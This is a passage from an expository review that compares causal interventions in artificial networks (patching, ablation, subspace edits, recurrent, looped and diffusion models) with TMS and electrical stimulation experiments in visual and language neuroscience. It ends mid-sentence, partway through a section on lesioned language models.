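Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two directions of patching are related. Restoring a component measures the effect that passes through that component alone. Disturbing it measures the same effect plus an interaction, which is the part that depends on what the rest of the network is doing:

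effect of disturbing = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction combines the results of four runs:

interaction = clean − (only this component clean) − (only this component corrupted) + corrupted

In the two-component example, the interaction is −1 when either component is enough on its own. Restoring one component then has an effect of 1, so disturbing one has an effect of 0. When both components are needed, the interaction is +1, and restoring one has an effect of 0 while disturbing one has an effect of 1.

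Transformers are prone to interactions because the residual stream carries information around every component. Later layers receive both the patched activation and the information that bypassed it. If they added the two, the interaction would be zero, but they usually combine them in more complicated ways.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects in GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs of prompts from the task that Wang and colleagues had used. Restoring one of the name movers raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Its interaction was −2.28, so disturbing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked among the 26 most important heads when disturbed, but only one did when restored. These heads contribute almost nothing unless the heads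 that use their output are also working normally.

The size of the interaction depends on how different the two prompts are. When the corrupted prompt changed only a word from singular to plural, disturbing and restoring ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When it replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

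Groups of heads also interact. Disturbing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but disturbing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Disturbing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already disturbed, because those heads then raised the wrong name's logit relative to the correct name's.

The effect of a TMS pulse to V5 presumably also includes interactions between V5 and other areas. To separate these from V5's own contribution, experimenters would have to measure what effect normal V5 activity has while the rest of the visual system responds to a different stimulus, which they cannot do. A large effect could therefore mean that V5 contributes a great deal by itself, or that other areas can do little with their own signals when V5 is disturbed.

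### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can lead to different conclusions even when researchers alter the same component in the same run. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) explains this with a simplified network in which each component adds to a single score. Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on two inputs, while ablation changes it by the component's whole contribution on one input, so either change can be large when the other is small.

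Suppose the correct score for input B is negative, and two components each contribute −0.5, for a total of −1. On input A, each contributes +1. Patching either component from A into B raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, which reverses the answer. Removing either component from B raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, which leaves the answer the same. A component can therefore be able to change the decision without being necessary for it.

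Khemais found the same pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values from a list of pairs, with questions in two different formats. Patching the output of the first layer's neurons gave a median recovery of 1.04 across 20 pairs of inputs and reversed the answer 85 per cent of the time. After the same output was ablated, the network still answered 57 per cent of questions correctly in the relevant format. Khemais ablated by editing weights instead of activations, but for a single component the two kinds of edit give identical results if they remove the same directions, so the choice of method does not explain the disagreement between patching and ablation.

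This network was small and its task artificial, so the figures may not carry over to large language models. But the arithmetic applies wherever a decision depends on the sum of several components' contributions. A weak ablation effect does not show that a component has little influence over the answer. Likewise, a TMS pulse that fails to impair performance does not show that the area has little influence, even if the pulse did silence it.

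### States the network never reaches by itself

In the examples so far, researchers replaced a component's entire activation. But they often suspect that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons, and replace only the part of the activation along that direction. Some use training to find a suitable subspace, a small set of directions. Others train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into learned features, and then change one feature.

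These finer interventions can create combinations of values that never occur normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show why with a geometric example. Suppose a component's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. If researchers combine the horizontal value of a point on the right edge with the vertical value of a point at the top, the result lies about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc, even though each value occurs normally.

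Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods: adding the average difference in activations between two classes of input, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching a trained subspace. All three moved activations outside their normal distribution. This is harmless for many purposes if the unusual part of the activation doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if that part activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs.

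In one example, a small network chooses class A if any of three units is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input changes the answer to A, as intended, but only by activating the third unit. The result seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, but the intervention produced that answer through a different mechanism from the one natural inputs use.

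*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a similar illusion with trained subspaces. A direction can have one part that distinguishes between inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but does not normally vary. Patching along this direction changes the answer, even though the network does not use it to represent the difference.

How often this happens in practice is less certain. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, so they would know which interventions relied on those pathways. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", the planted pathways accounted for 81 to 100 per cent of the successes of subspaces trained on the altered models, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how far a patched activation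 lay from natural ones did not reliably identify the misleading successes, which in this task tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were.

In the unaltered models, by contrast, at most 0.8 per cent of the successes of standard interventions depended on unusual activity in later neurons. Liu and Chen found no such cases for patches of the whole activation. In one model, the main exception was a subspace search that had to avoid the most obvious directions, and about 30 per cent of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious. These results are reassuring about ordinary patches. However, the test detected less than 3 per cent of misleading successes when the planted pathway kept each neuron within its normal range, so the results do not rule out hidden pathways that work through unusual combinations of normal values.

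A TMS pulse departs further from normal activity than any of these patches. It makes many neurons fire almost simultaneously, and some of the impulses travel backwards along axons, which ordinary visual signals do not do. If a pulse changes what someone sees, part of the change may come from neural responses that no real image would produce.

### How precise each method is

Interventions on networks have four advantages over TMS:

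| | Artificial network | TMS |
|---|---|---|
| Site | the exact component that the researcher chooses | a patch of cortex that varies between people and may include neighbouring areas |
| Value | the exact numbers that the researcher chooses | an unknown pattern of firing, often followed by inhibition |
| Repeatability | the same input and intervention give the same output | the response varies with the state of the brain |
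| Comparison | the same run with and without the intervention | different trials with and without a pulse |

The last row matters most for causal claims. As Asiaee notes, the input and the intervention fully determine a network's output. Researchers can therefore run the same input with and without the intervention and subtract one output from the other to get the effect on that input. Each trial with a person happens only once, either with a pulse or without it, so the experimenter can only estimate an average effect. This is why timing experiments need so many trials.

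Averages are still necessary in network research when a claim covers more than a few prompts. Asiaee points out that researchers often test a few thousand prompts and report a single number without a margin of error. Some also check the results as they go and adjust the test in response, which can make a chance result look convincing.

Although a fixed intervention is repeatable, a procedure that searches for an intervention may not be. When Liu and Chen repeated part of their experiment on a different graphics processor, with the same code and random seed, some of the scores for detecting misleading successes changed by up to 0.21 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was partly because training had produced slightly different subspaces.

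Control over the site also does not guarantee that researchers have found the place they are looking for. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites a study by Hase and colleagues that used patching to identify where a language model seemed to store a fact. That location did not predict which layer was best to edit to change the fact.

### Path patching and the two-coil experiment

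The TMS experiment closest to path patching is Pascual-Leone and Walsh's, which evoked a moving phosphene by stimulating V5 and then disrupted it with a weak pulse over V1. It also comes closer than most to restoring activity, since the first pulse produces an experience instead of impairing one. But that pulse does not recreate V5's response to a particular stimulus; it produces only a moving flash.

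The second pulse acts on an area, so it cannot isolate a connection as path patching does. To isolate the route from V5 to V1, an experimenter would have to prevent V1 from receiving the signals that the first pulse sent, while leaving the rest of V1's activity alone. A pulse over V1 also disturbs its signalling with V2 and V3, and adds activity of its own. The closest network experiment would be to activate one component, ablate another and see whether the effect of the activation disappears.

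That experiment cannot distinguish between two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens it. Ablating B weakens the effect in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them by altering what A sends to the output without altering what it sends to B. If the output changes, A must affect it directly.

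The same ambiguity affects the phosphene result. V1 may be a necessary stage between V5 and awareness, or it may strengthen a signal that V5 also sends elsewhere. In the second case, disrupting V1 could still abolish the phosphene if it was already faint.

The two methods also differ in the direction of the connections they test. Path patching in a transformer tests connections from earlier layers to later ones, because information flows only in that direction within a forward pass. The phosphene experiment tests a feedback connection, from V5 back to V1.

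## What corresponds to time in an artificial network

A wiring diagram of the visual system shows V1 once, even if a task depends on V1 at two moments, whereas an unrolled graph shows each area once per time step. V1 at step 1 and V1 at step 3 are separate nodes in the unrolled graph, and every connection points forward in time, including the back-projections from V5 to V1.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain that any recurrent network (one whose connections form loops) can be redrawn as a deeper network without loops if it runs for a limited number of steps. The deeper network computes the same output. Many of its connections are exact copies of each other, because a connection such as the one from V1 to V5 has the same strength at every step.

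An ideal pulse would change one node of this graph, such as V5 at step 2, and let V5 respond normally to its inputs at every other step. A permanent lesion removes V5 at every step. A real magnetic pulse changes several nodes, because it spreads to neighbouring areas and its effects continue after it ends.

### A two-area example

Suppose V1 receives the stimulus plus whatever value V5 had one step earlier, and V5 receives whatever value V1 had one step earlier:

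V1(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + V5(*t* − 1)

V5(*t*) = V1(*t* − 1)

The stimulus *x* is 1 at step 1 and 0 at every other step, and both areas start at 0. The network's output is the value of V1 at step 3.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| V5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The signal travels from V1 to V5 and back. Setting V1 to 0 at step 1 or step 3 changes the answer from 1 to 0, but doing so at step 2 has no effect because V1 is already 0. Setting V5 to 0 changes the answer only at step 2. Silvanto, Lavie and Walsh found the same order, V1 then V5 then V1, in an experiment with moving dots.

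If the pulse silences an area for two steps instead of one, the windows change:

| Pulse starts at | V1 silenced for one step | V1 silenced for two steps | V5 silenced for one step | V5 silenced for two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are the network's outputs, so 0 means the pulse did harm. With the longer pulse, V1's two windows merge into one that opens at step 0, before the stimulus appears. The double dissociation also disappears, because there is no longer a starting step at which a V5 pulse does harm and a V1 pulse does not.

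Magnetic pulses also add activity. Suppose a pulse adds 1 to V5 for one step. At step 2, this raises the answer from 1 to 2. At step 1, it has no effect on the answer, because the extra activity reaches V1 at step 2 and cannot return there until step 4. At step 0, the extra activity reaches V1 together with the stimulus, and the answer is 2 again. Pulses to V5 therefore change the answer in two separate windows, although the task needs V5 only once. Stevens and colleagues explained their early V5 window similarly. Activity in this example circulates without fading, so some even earlier pulses would also change the answer, whereas in a brain the activity would presumably die away.

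In a comparison network that has no back-projection and gives its answer from V5 at step 2, V1 matters only at step 1. If each pulse silences one area for one step, a second window in which pulses to V1 affect the answer distinguishes the network with feedback from the one without. The number of windows is a much less reliable sign of feedback if pulses last longer or add activity.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018) describes models in which, as in the example, one step is a single layer processing its input and passing on the result. It contrasts them with the usual practice of treating a whole pass from input to output as one step. Under that practice, V5 would receive V1's signal within the same step, so V5(*t*) would equal V1(*t*), and the answer would be ready in V1 at step 2. V1 would matter at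 steps 1 and 2, and V5 at step 1. V5's window would coincide with V1's first window only because the modeller had defined a step differently.

### Candidates for time

TMS experimenters ask when a visual area is needed. The same question makes sense for a network component only if the component can act at more than one moment. Reproducing the sequence from V1 to V5 and back is possible only if a later component can also influence an earlier one. Artificial networks have several kinds of order, and only some meet these conditions.

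| Candidate | What is ordered | Does the same component act again? | Can later components influence earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | layers within one pass | no, unless layers share weights | no |
| Token position | places in the text | yes, at every position | not within a pass |
| Generation step | passes that each add one token | yes | yes, through the chosen token |
| Recurrent or looped step | repeated updates of the same network or block | yes | yes, at the next step |
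| Diffusion step | passes that each remove noise from an image | yes | yes, through the partly finished image |

### Layer depth

Depth in an ordinary transformer corresponds to both time and location, although interpretability researchers often call layers "early" or "late" as if it were only time. Each layer has its own weights and acts once on each token, so moving an intervention from layer 10 to layer 11 changes both the component and the time of the intervention. This is like moving the coil from V1 to V5 while also delaying the pulse.

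Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note that the one-way networks used in computer vision have no meaningful dynamics, because each unit turns its input into an output instantly. Biological neurons respond gradually, so even a one-way pathway in the brain has a time course, and a pulse can disturb an area while its response is still building up. Artificial layers also have no conduction delays between them. Zeki could infer a bypass to V5 partly from how early signals arrived there. A transformer's residual stream also lets information bypass layers, but there are no arrival times that would reveal this. Researchers can instead read the possible routes from the network's design.

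Patching activations from one run into another at different depths can locate where the runs begin to differ. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied a 28-layer model that often used a word that the prompt had forbidden. Rana copied activations from runs without this instruction into runs with it. In layers 20 to 27, counting from 0, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 when the model had obeyed and lowered it by up to 0.15 when the model had disobeyed. Patching early layers had no effect. The decrease is less surprising given that in 27 per cent of failures the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely.

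In this task, the early layers process the words of the instruction at those words' own positions, and attention brings the result to the position of the answer in later layers. The patching curve therefore shows where the instruction's effect appears, but is little evidence of when any particular component is necessary.

Depth would be a better counterpart to time if neighbouring layers shared their weights, because they would then be the same component acting repeatedly. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite a proof that residual networks, a common type of vision network in which layers add to a running sum, are equivalent to recurrent networks if the layers share weights. Networks trained with shared weights performed about as well on image recognition as those without.

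### Token position

In a transformer's unrolled graph, each combination of layer and token position is a node. A layer uses the same weights at every position, so researchers can disable an attention head at one position and leave it working at the others. Disabling the head at every position is like a lesion, while disabling it at one position is more like a magnetic pulse.

If researchers repeated this at each position, they could plot the damage against position, as TMS experimenters plot errors against pulse delay. Some of the curves would be narrow, like those of most heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. But the window of positions where damage occurs depends on the content of the text, whereas pulse delay measures elapsed time whatever the brain is processing. If someone inserted ten words before the repeated name, the window of a head that works at that name would move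 ten words later.

Depth and position together also give only a partial order, whereas events in every area of a brain can be timed by the same clock. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. Layer 5 at the third token can therefore influence layer 20 at the ninth, but layer 20 at the third token and layer 5 at the ninth cannot influence each other, so neither comes first causally. When a model processes a prompt, it usually computes all the positions in parallel, so the order of calculation on the chip also differs from the order of reading.

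The restriction on direction also rules out a loop like the one between V5 and V1. An early layer processing the ninth token cannot use anything a late layer computed about the third.

### How long a change at one position lasts

Each attention layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The keys help determine which positions later tokens attend to, and the values are the information passed to those tokens. Suppose researchers disable a component in layer 10 at the fifth token. This changes the residual stream at that token from layer 10 upwards, which changes the keys and values that the higher layers store for it. The component works normally again at the sixth token, but the altered keys and values can still affect every later token.

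The intervention is less temporary than a magnetic pulse because the altered keys and values do not fade, although later tokens may not attend to them. If researchers disable a head while the model processes a prompt and restore it before the model answers, the effects can still reach the answer through the stored keys and values. To remove these effects, the researchers would have to process the prompt again.

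Some language models have no such store. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that state-space models summarise the text so far in a hidden state of fixed size, which they update with each token. A disturbance of this state passes into the next state, where new input can dilute or overwrite it. In Mamba, the model they mainly studied, the input helps determine how strongly each token changes the state, so how long a disturbance lasts should depend on the tokens that follow. A disturbance in brain tissue behaves more like this than like one in a transformer's stored keys and values.

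### Choosing an option and naming its letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) combined depth and position in a study of multiple-choice questions. Their prompts listed four options labelled A to D and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token had to be a letter. They tested two models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. The probes could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer". To find out what this signal represented, the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in the same order. At the line break, the probes still identified the position of the winning option but not its new letter. They could identify the letter only near the end of the prompt.

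The researchers then took the part of the residual stream that the probes used from a clean run and patched it into a run in which either the correct letter or the correct content had moved. Recovery was negligible at the line break and at the word "Answer", rose at the colon, and rose sharply at the final bracket, where it exceeded 1.

The activations therefore contained the winning option well before patching this signal could control the answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and later attach its letter. The results fit that account, but the failed patches at the line break do not show that the signal there is unused, since the model may use it only in combination with other signals.

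Some earlier patches did work. At the ends of individual options, the researchers patched a single direction that separates correct options from incorrect ones:

| Model | Recovery when the letter had moved | Recovery when the content had moved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.38 |

These figures are for patches between options with the same letter. When the researchers instead matched options by content, recovery ranged from −0.28 to 0.05. This suggests that the signal for correctness is partly tied to the letter even while the model is still reading the options, which makes it harder to divide the process cleanly into two stages.

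The results look like two critical windows, one at the options and one at the final bracket, with a gap between them, but the researchers patched different directions in each case. To establish the gap, they would need to patch the same directions at every position, just as a TMS experimenter has to keep the pulse strength constant across delays.

### Generation steps

When a language model generates text, each token chosen from the last layer's output enters the first layer on the next pass, so late layers can influence early ones. This is the nearest thing to a back-projection in an ordinary language model, but it carries little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream holds thousands of numbers at each position. If an intervention leaves the chosen token unchanged, it can affect later steps only through the stored keys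 and values.

When a model reasons at length before answering, researchers can intervene at many steps. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences per solution. The estimated importance of each sentence depended on the type of intervention.

One method was to stop the model after a sentence, make it answer immediately, repeat this 100 times, and compare the answers with those the model gave when stopped just before the sentence. Sentences that carried out calculations changed these forced answers most.

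In another test, they removed a sentence and had the model continue from that point, again 100 times. They selected the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those from continuations that kept the original. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or changed course mattered more than calculations.

The results differ because a calculation may follow almost inevitably from an earlier plan. A model that loses the calculation can redo it later, so the final answer hardly changes. Forcing an answer shows when the necessary information has become available, while resampling shows which sentences influence the outcome when the model has time to recover. A pulse experiment can give either kind of result, depending on whether the participant must respond at once or can keep looking.

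Bogdan and colleagues also prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, without changing the text, and measured how far the probabilities of those tokens shifted. This intervention targets a sentence written at one moment but lasts for the rest of the solution, so it resembles the loss of a single memory more than a magnetic pulse. Its results correlated only weakly with those of resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences between them.

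*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises the attention method for measuring changes across all possible tokens instead of the effect on the sentence the model wrote. It also points out that the method removes only one sentence at a time, so it could miss redundant sentences.

None of these interventions disables a chosen component for one sentence and then restores it, which would match TMS more closely. Bogdan and colleagues ablated a group of attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, and accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. Like a lesion, this ablation shows that the heads matter but not when they matter.

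### Another meaning of "critical window"

Research on generative models also uses the term "critical window". In *Critical windows* (2024), it means a short interval during image generation in which some feature of the final image becomes fixed. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, extended the idea to language models. They cut off different amounts from the end of a finished answer and had the model complete each shortened version 100 times. If the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 between one cut and the next, they counted the text between them as a critical window.

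On a set of mathematics problems, such windows appeared in 42.2 per cent of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2 per cent from Phi-3 and 16.6 per cent from Qwen-2.5-7B. Answers with a window were correct less often than those without one, by 36 to 46 percentage points. In one example, the window contained the first statement of the correct formula.

This method identifies when the text commits the model to an answer. Unlike a TMS experiment, it does not test a particular component, and the model need not do anything difficult in the window. Li and colleagues also had a model fill in sentences by choosing between pairs of words, such as "Pirate" and "Ninja". The probability of repeating the original choices jumped exactly where the text first revealed each choice. Either word was acceptable, so the jump reflected a partly random selection that constrained the later text.

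### Recurrent steps

Recurrent networks come closest to the two-area example. The same units act at every step, feedback can reach earlier areas, and researchers can disable a unit for any number of steps.

Some experiments on recurrent vision models resemble timed experiments on people. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017) added a loop to the top layer of an image-recognition network. The network recognised partly hidden objects better when the loop ran for more steps. The researchers then showed it a visual mask at different delays after the image, as they had done with people, and the mask impaired its performance. But a mask replaces the input, so it interrupts later processing throughout the network and can't show which area was needed.

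Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, found that recurrent connections carried information about an object's location, orientation and size, which the networks used to recognise objects in cluttered images. Silencing an early area after the first pass should therefore impair recognition more for cluttered images than for plain ones. This would resemble the results of TMS experiments, which have found a late period when stimulating V1 has an effect for complicated images but not for simple ones.

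Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to produce one of four rhythms after a brief cue. Each time step represents a millisecond, and each unit has its own time constant, which determines how quickly it responds to a change in its input. The researchers disabled units either by silencing them (zero ablation) or by freezing them at their average output for that rhythm.

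Freezing the fastest units almost eliminated the faster rhythms, while freezing the slowest ones did much less harm. The figures are the median share of each rhythm's power that remained:

| Units frozen | Alpha (8–13 Hz) | Beta (14–29 Hz) | Gamma (30–50 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 10 per cent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slowest 10 per cent | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Theta, the slowest rhythm, depended on units of all speeds, and disabling any tenth of them abolished or greatly weakened it. Silencing the slow units also weakened the beta and gamma rhythms, but freezing them did not. Yamaguti and Nakamura attribute the weakening to the loss of the units' average output, which helps keep the rest of the network in the right state. A magnetic pulse that inhibits an area could have a similar side effect.

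The experiment is still closer to a lesion than to a pulse, because the units stayed disabled throughout each rhythm. As Yamaguti and Nakamura acknowledge, it therefore cannot separate the units' role in starting a rhythm from their role in maintaining it. Freezing the units for, say, 50 ms after a rhythm had started would test their role in maintaining it.

These networks also show why a disturbance can outlast the response of any single unit. The longest time constant of any unit was typically 72 ms, but the slowest pattern of activity across the network took about 211 ms to decay. This pattern was slower than the slowest unit in 18 of the 20 networks. The 211 ms figure comes from a simplified calculation without input, so it doesn't measure how long a pulse would affect an actual rhythm. It does suggest that how long a disturbance lasts depends on the connections between units as well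 as the units themselves, which is likely true of cortex too.

The effect of an intervention also depends on how a network carries information between steps. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) compared three models that had to detect changes between images. Disturbing the recurrent model strongly altered its behaviour, and the changes matched the effects of electrical stimulation in monkeys. Disturbing a model that kept its memory as extra tokens had a weak effect.

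### Looped transformers

A looped transformer passes its residual stream through the same block of layers several times. The block therefore acts repeatedly on the same token, and its last layer can influence its first, neither of which normally happens in a transformer.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small models to follow a chain of links between 16 points. The prompt listed the links in random order and gave a starting point and a number of moves, and the model had to name the point at the end. One model ran a block of four layers eight times. The researchers gave it two prompts with the same links but different starting points. After a chosen iteration, they copied the second run's activations at the answer's position into the first run, then ran the remaining iterations.

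In two of three trained copies of the model, every answer matched the second prompt if the patch came after iteration 2 or later. In the third copy, this happened only from iteration 6 onward. The effect of the same patch to the same block therefore depended on the iteration, as the effect of a magnetic pulse depends on its delay.

Unlike the effect of TMS, the effect of patching does not fall again when the intervention comes late. A patch near the end carries an almost finished answer, so it works even when little computation remains. The experiment shows when the activations at the answer's position become sufficient to determine the outcome. Finding out when the block stops being necessary would require disabling it at one iteration at a time.

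The amount of progress per iteration also varies between models. A model with 16 iterations made about one move in each, while a model with four made several per iteration. Networks of equal depth can differ even more sharply in their sequence of stages. Sesodia and colleagues compared a looped model that runs four layers eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. On a four-move problem, the looped model's intermediate points became readable one after another, and it had the answer by layer 16. In the ordinary transformer, no point beyond the start became readable until layer 26, and all of them were readable by layer 30.

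The looped model's activations may not simply record the current point in the chain. If they did, a model given activations copied from a prompt with different links should continue from the copied point using the links in its own prompt. Only one of five trained copies of the model did so.

### Diffusion steps

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with random noise and remove some of it at each step. The same network runs at every step, and its output becomes its next input. Usually nothing else passes between steps, so a disturbance inside the network affects later steps only through the change it makes to the unfinished image.

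In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) edited learned features at different stages of generation in Stable Diffusion, which took 50 steps per image. To move an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere. This worked early but not later. In the middle stages, edits could change the image's style without changing its layout. Near the end, they changed only small details of texture.

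The layout was present in the network's activations before the first step had finished, when the model's output showed no visible sign of it. Researchers could also read information from the network before it appeared in the output in Wong's experiment, but here editing at that early stage did change the result.

A diffusion model has two kinds of order, depth within the network and the sequence of steps, so an edit to one part of the network at one step closely matches a node such as V5 at step 2. But *SharedSAE* (2026) found that activity related to a concept shifts from early parts of the network towards later parts as the noise decreases, so an edit that stops working at a later step may have missed features that are now active elsewhere.

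A late edit to the layout might fail even if the network is still processing the layout. At step 45 of 50, for example, the image contains little noise and the network has only a few steps left to alter it. To test whether this caused the failure, researchers could add noise back to the image after the edit and let the model finish again. If the object then moved, the original edit had come too late to show its effect.

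## Experiments that perturb artificial networks as if they were brains

Some researchers have tested the analogy between brains and networks directly by applying an intervention used on one to the other and comparing the results. The vision studies involve electrical stimulation in monkeys. Most of the other studies concern aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage.

### Choosing where to stimulate a monkey's brain

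A current from an electrode mainly affects the neurons closest to it. Units in an ordinary artificial network have no physical positions, so none are neighbours. A topographic network gives each unit a place on a flat sheet, and training encourages nearby units to respond similarly, as nearby neurons in visual cortex often do.

Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, used such a network to simulate earlier experiments that applied electrical stimulation, optogenetic silencing or muscimol to inferior temporal cortex, which monkeys use to recognise objects. They based the size and spread of each intervention's effect on recordings from neurons, without fitting anything to the animals' behaviour. The network reproduced all five behavioural results they tested, though only qualitatively. A network trained without the spatial rule,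 with its units in random positions, reproduced one of the five.

*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to plan new experiments. Using electrode grids in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, the researchers recorded responses to 4,000 images. They then placed a simulated grid on the network's sheet where the network's responses best matched the recordings, which gave each real electrode a counterpart in the network.

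Simulated stimulation changed the activity of a unit at distance *d* from the electrode by

Δr(*d*) = min(r(base) + γ*f*, r(max)) × exp(−*d*/λ)

where r(base) is a normal firing rate of 30 Hz, *f* is the frequency of the electrical pulses, γ is how much each extra pulse per second raises the rate, and r(max) is a ceiling of 200 Hz. The distance λ is greater for stronger currents. At that distance from the electrode, the change is 37 per cent of its value at the electrode itself.

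For each site, the researchers generated a sequence of seven images that changed gradually along the dimension to which the site responded. The monkey saw an image and chose which end of the sequence it resembled. The researchers used the network to predict how far stimulation would shift these choices, then tested the combinations of site and images with the largest predicted shifts.

| | Experiment 1 (two monkeys) | Experiment 2 (one monkey) |
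|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | 0.53 (p = 0.0012) | 0.09 (p = 0.8) |
| Overall shift in the intended direction | not significant | significant (p = 0.043) |

Each experiment supports a different half of the claim. In the first, the network predicted which combinations would work better, but stimulation did not reliably shift choices overall. Stimulation did shift choices in the second, though the network could not predict where it would work best. The second monkey could not take part because its electrode signals had deteriorated. Mehrer and colleagues did not test randomly chosen sites and images, so it is unclear how much the network's guidance helped.

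In a later version of the paper, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) report that the network explained at most 27 per cent of the variation in the recorded responses. In one monkey, an otherwise identical network without spatial training did about as well. The spatial layout was therefore useful because it determined which units the simulated current reached, not because it made the network better at predicting what neurons respond to.

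Mehrer and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to TMS. The simulated disturbance would have to cover several areas and include the inhibition that often follows a magnetic pulse, whereas their formula only adds activity. It would also need a time course, but the formula has no term for time, so it can predict which of two sites is more effective but not which of two pulse delays is.

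### Removing the units that respond to language

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, all 12 items long. They ranked every unit, meaning each number in a layer's output, by how reliably it was higher for sentences. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units, so the top 1 per cent contains about 1,300.

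They then ablated the top units in ten of the models. With the top 1 per cent of units ablated, the models responded to "The quick brown fox" with gibberish. When the same number of random units were ablated instead, four of the five models shown as examples still completed the sentence correctly. Ablating only the top 0.125 per cent lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with a standardised effect of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units.

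Damaging random units, like stimulating a control site in a TMS experiment, rules out the possibility that any damage of this size would be equally harmful. However, the random units may differ from the targeted ones in layer or activation size, even if their number is the same. Similarly, a coil may produce a weaker field in the cortex at a control site than at the target.

Gibberish from a perturbed language model is also hard to interpret. The model can only respond in words, so it could still have other abilities that its output doesn't show. Similarly, people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still reason and do arithmetic.

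Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found less evidence of a single language network. They identified circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five formal tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and five functional tasks tested abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge. The circuits for formal tasks had little overlap with each other, but they performed other formal tasks better than functional ones.

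The two methods may detect different things. The localiser compares sentences with nonsense, so it can pick out units that support language in general. A circuit search usually compares two similar sentences, such as one about a key and one about several keys, so it misses components that process both the same way.

### Artificial aphasias

Ablating language units shows that a model gets worse, but not whether it fails as a person would, so *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* compares the symptoms of damaged models with those of people with aphasia. The researchers damaged five models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights to zero in one of seven matrices in a single layer, and the undamaged model served as a fifth level of severity. Four of the matrices belong to the attention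 mechanism and three to the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately.

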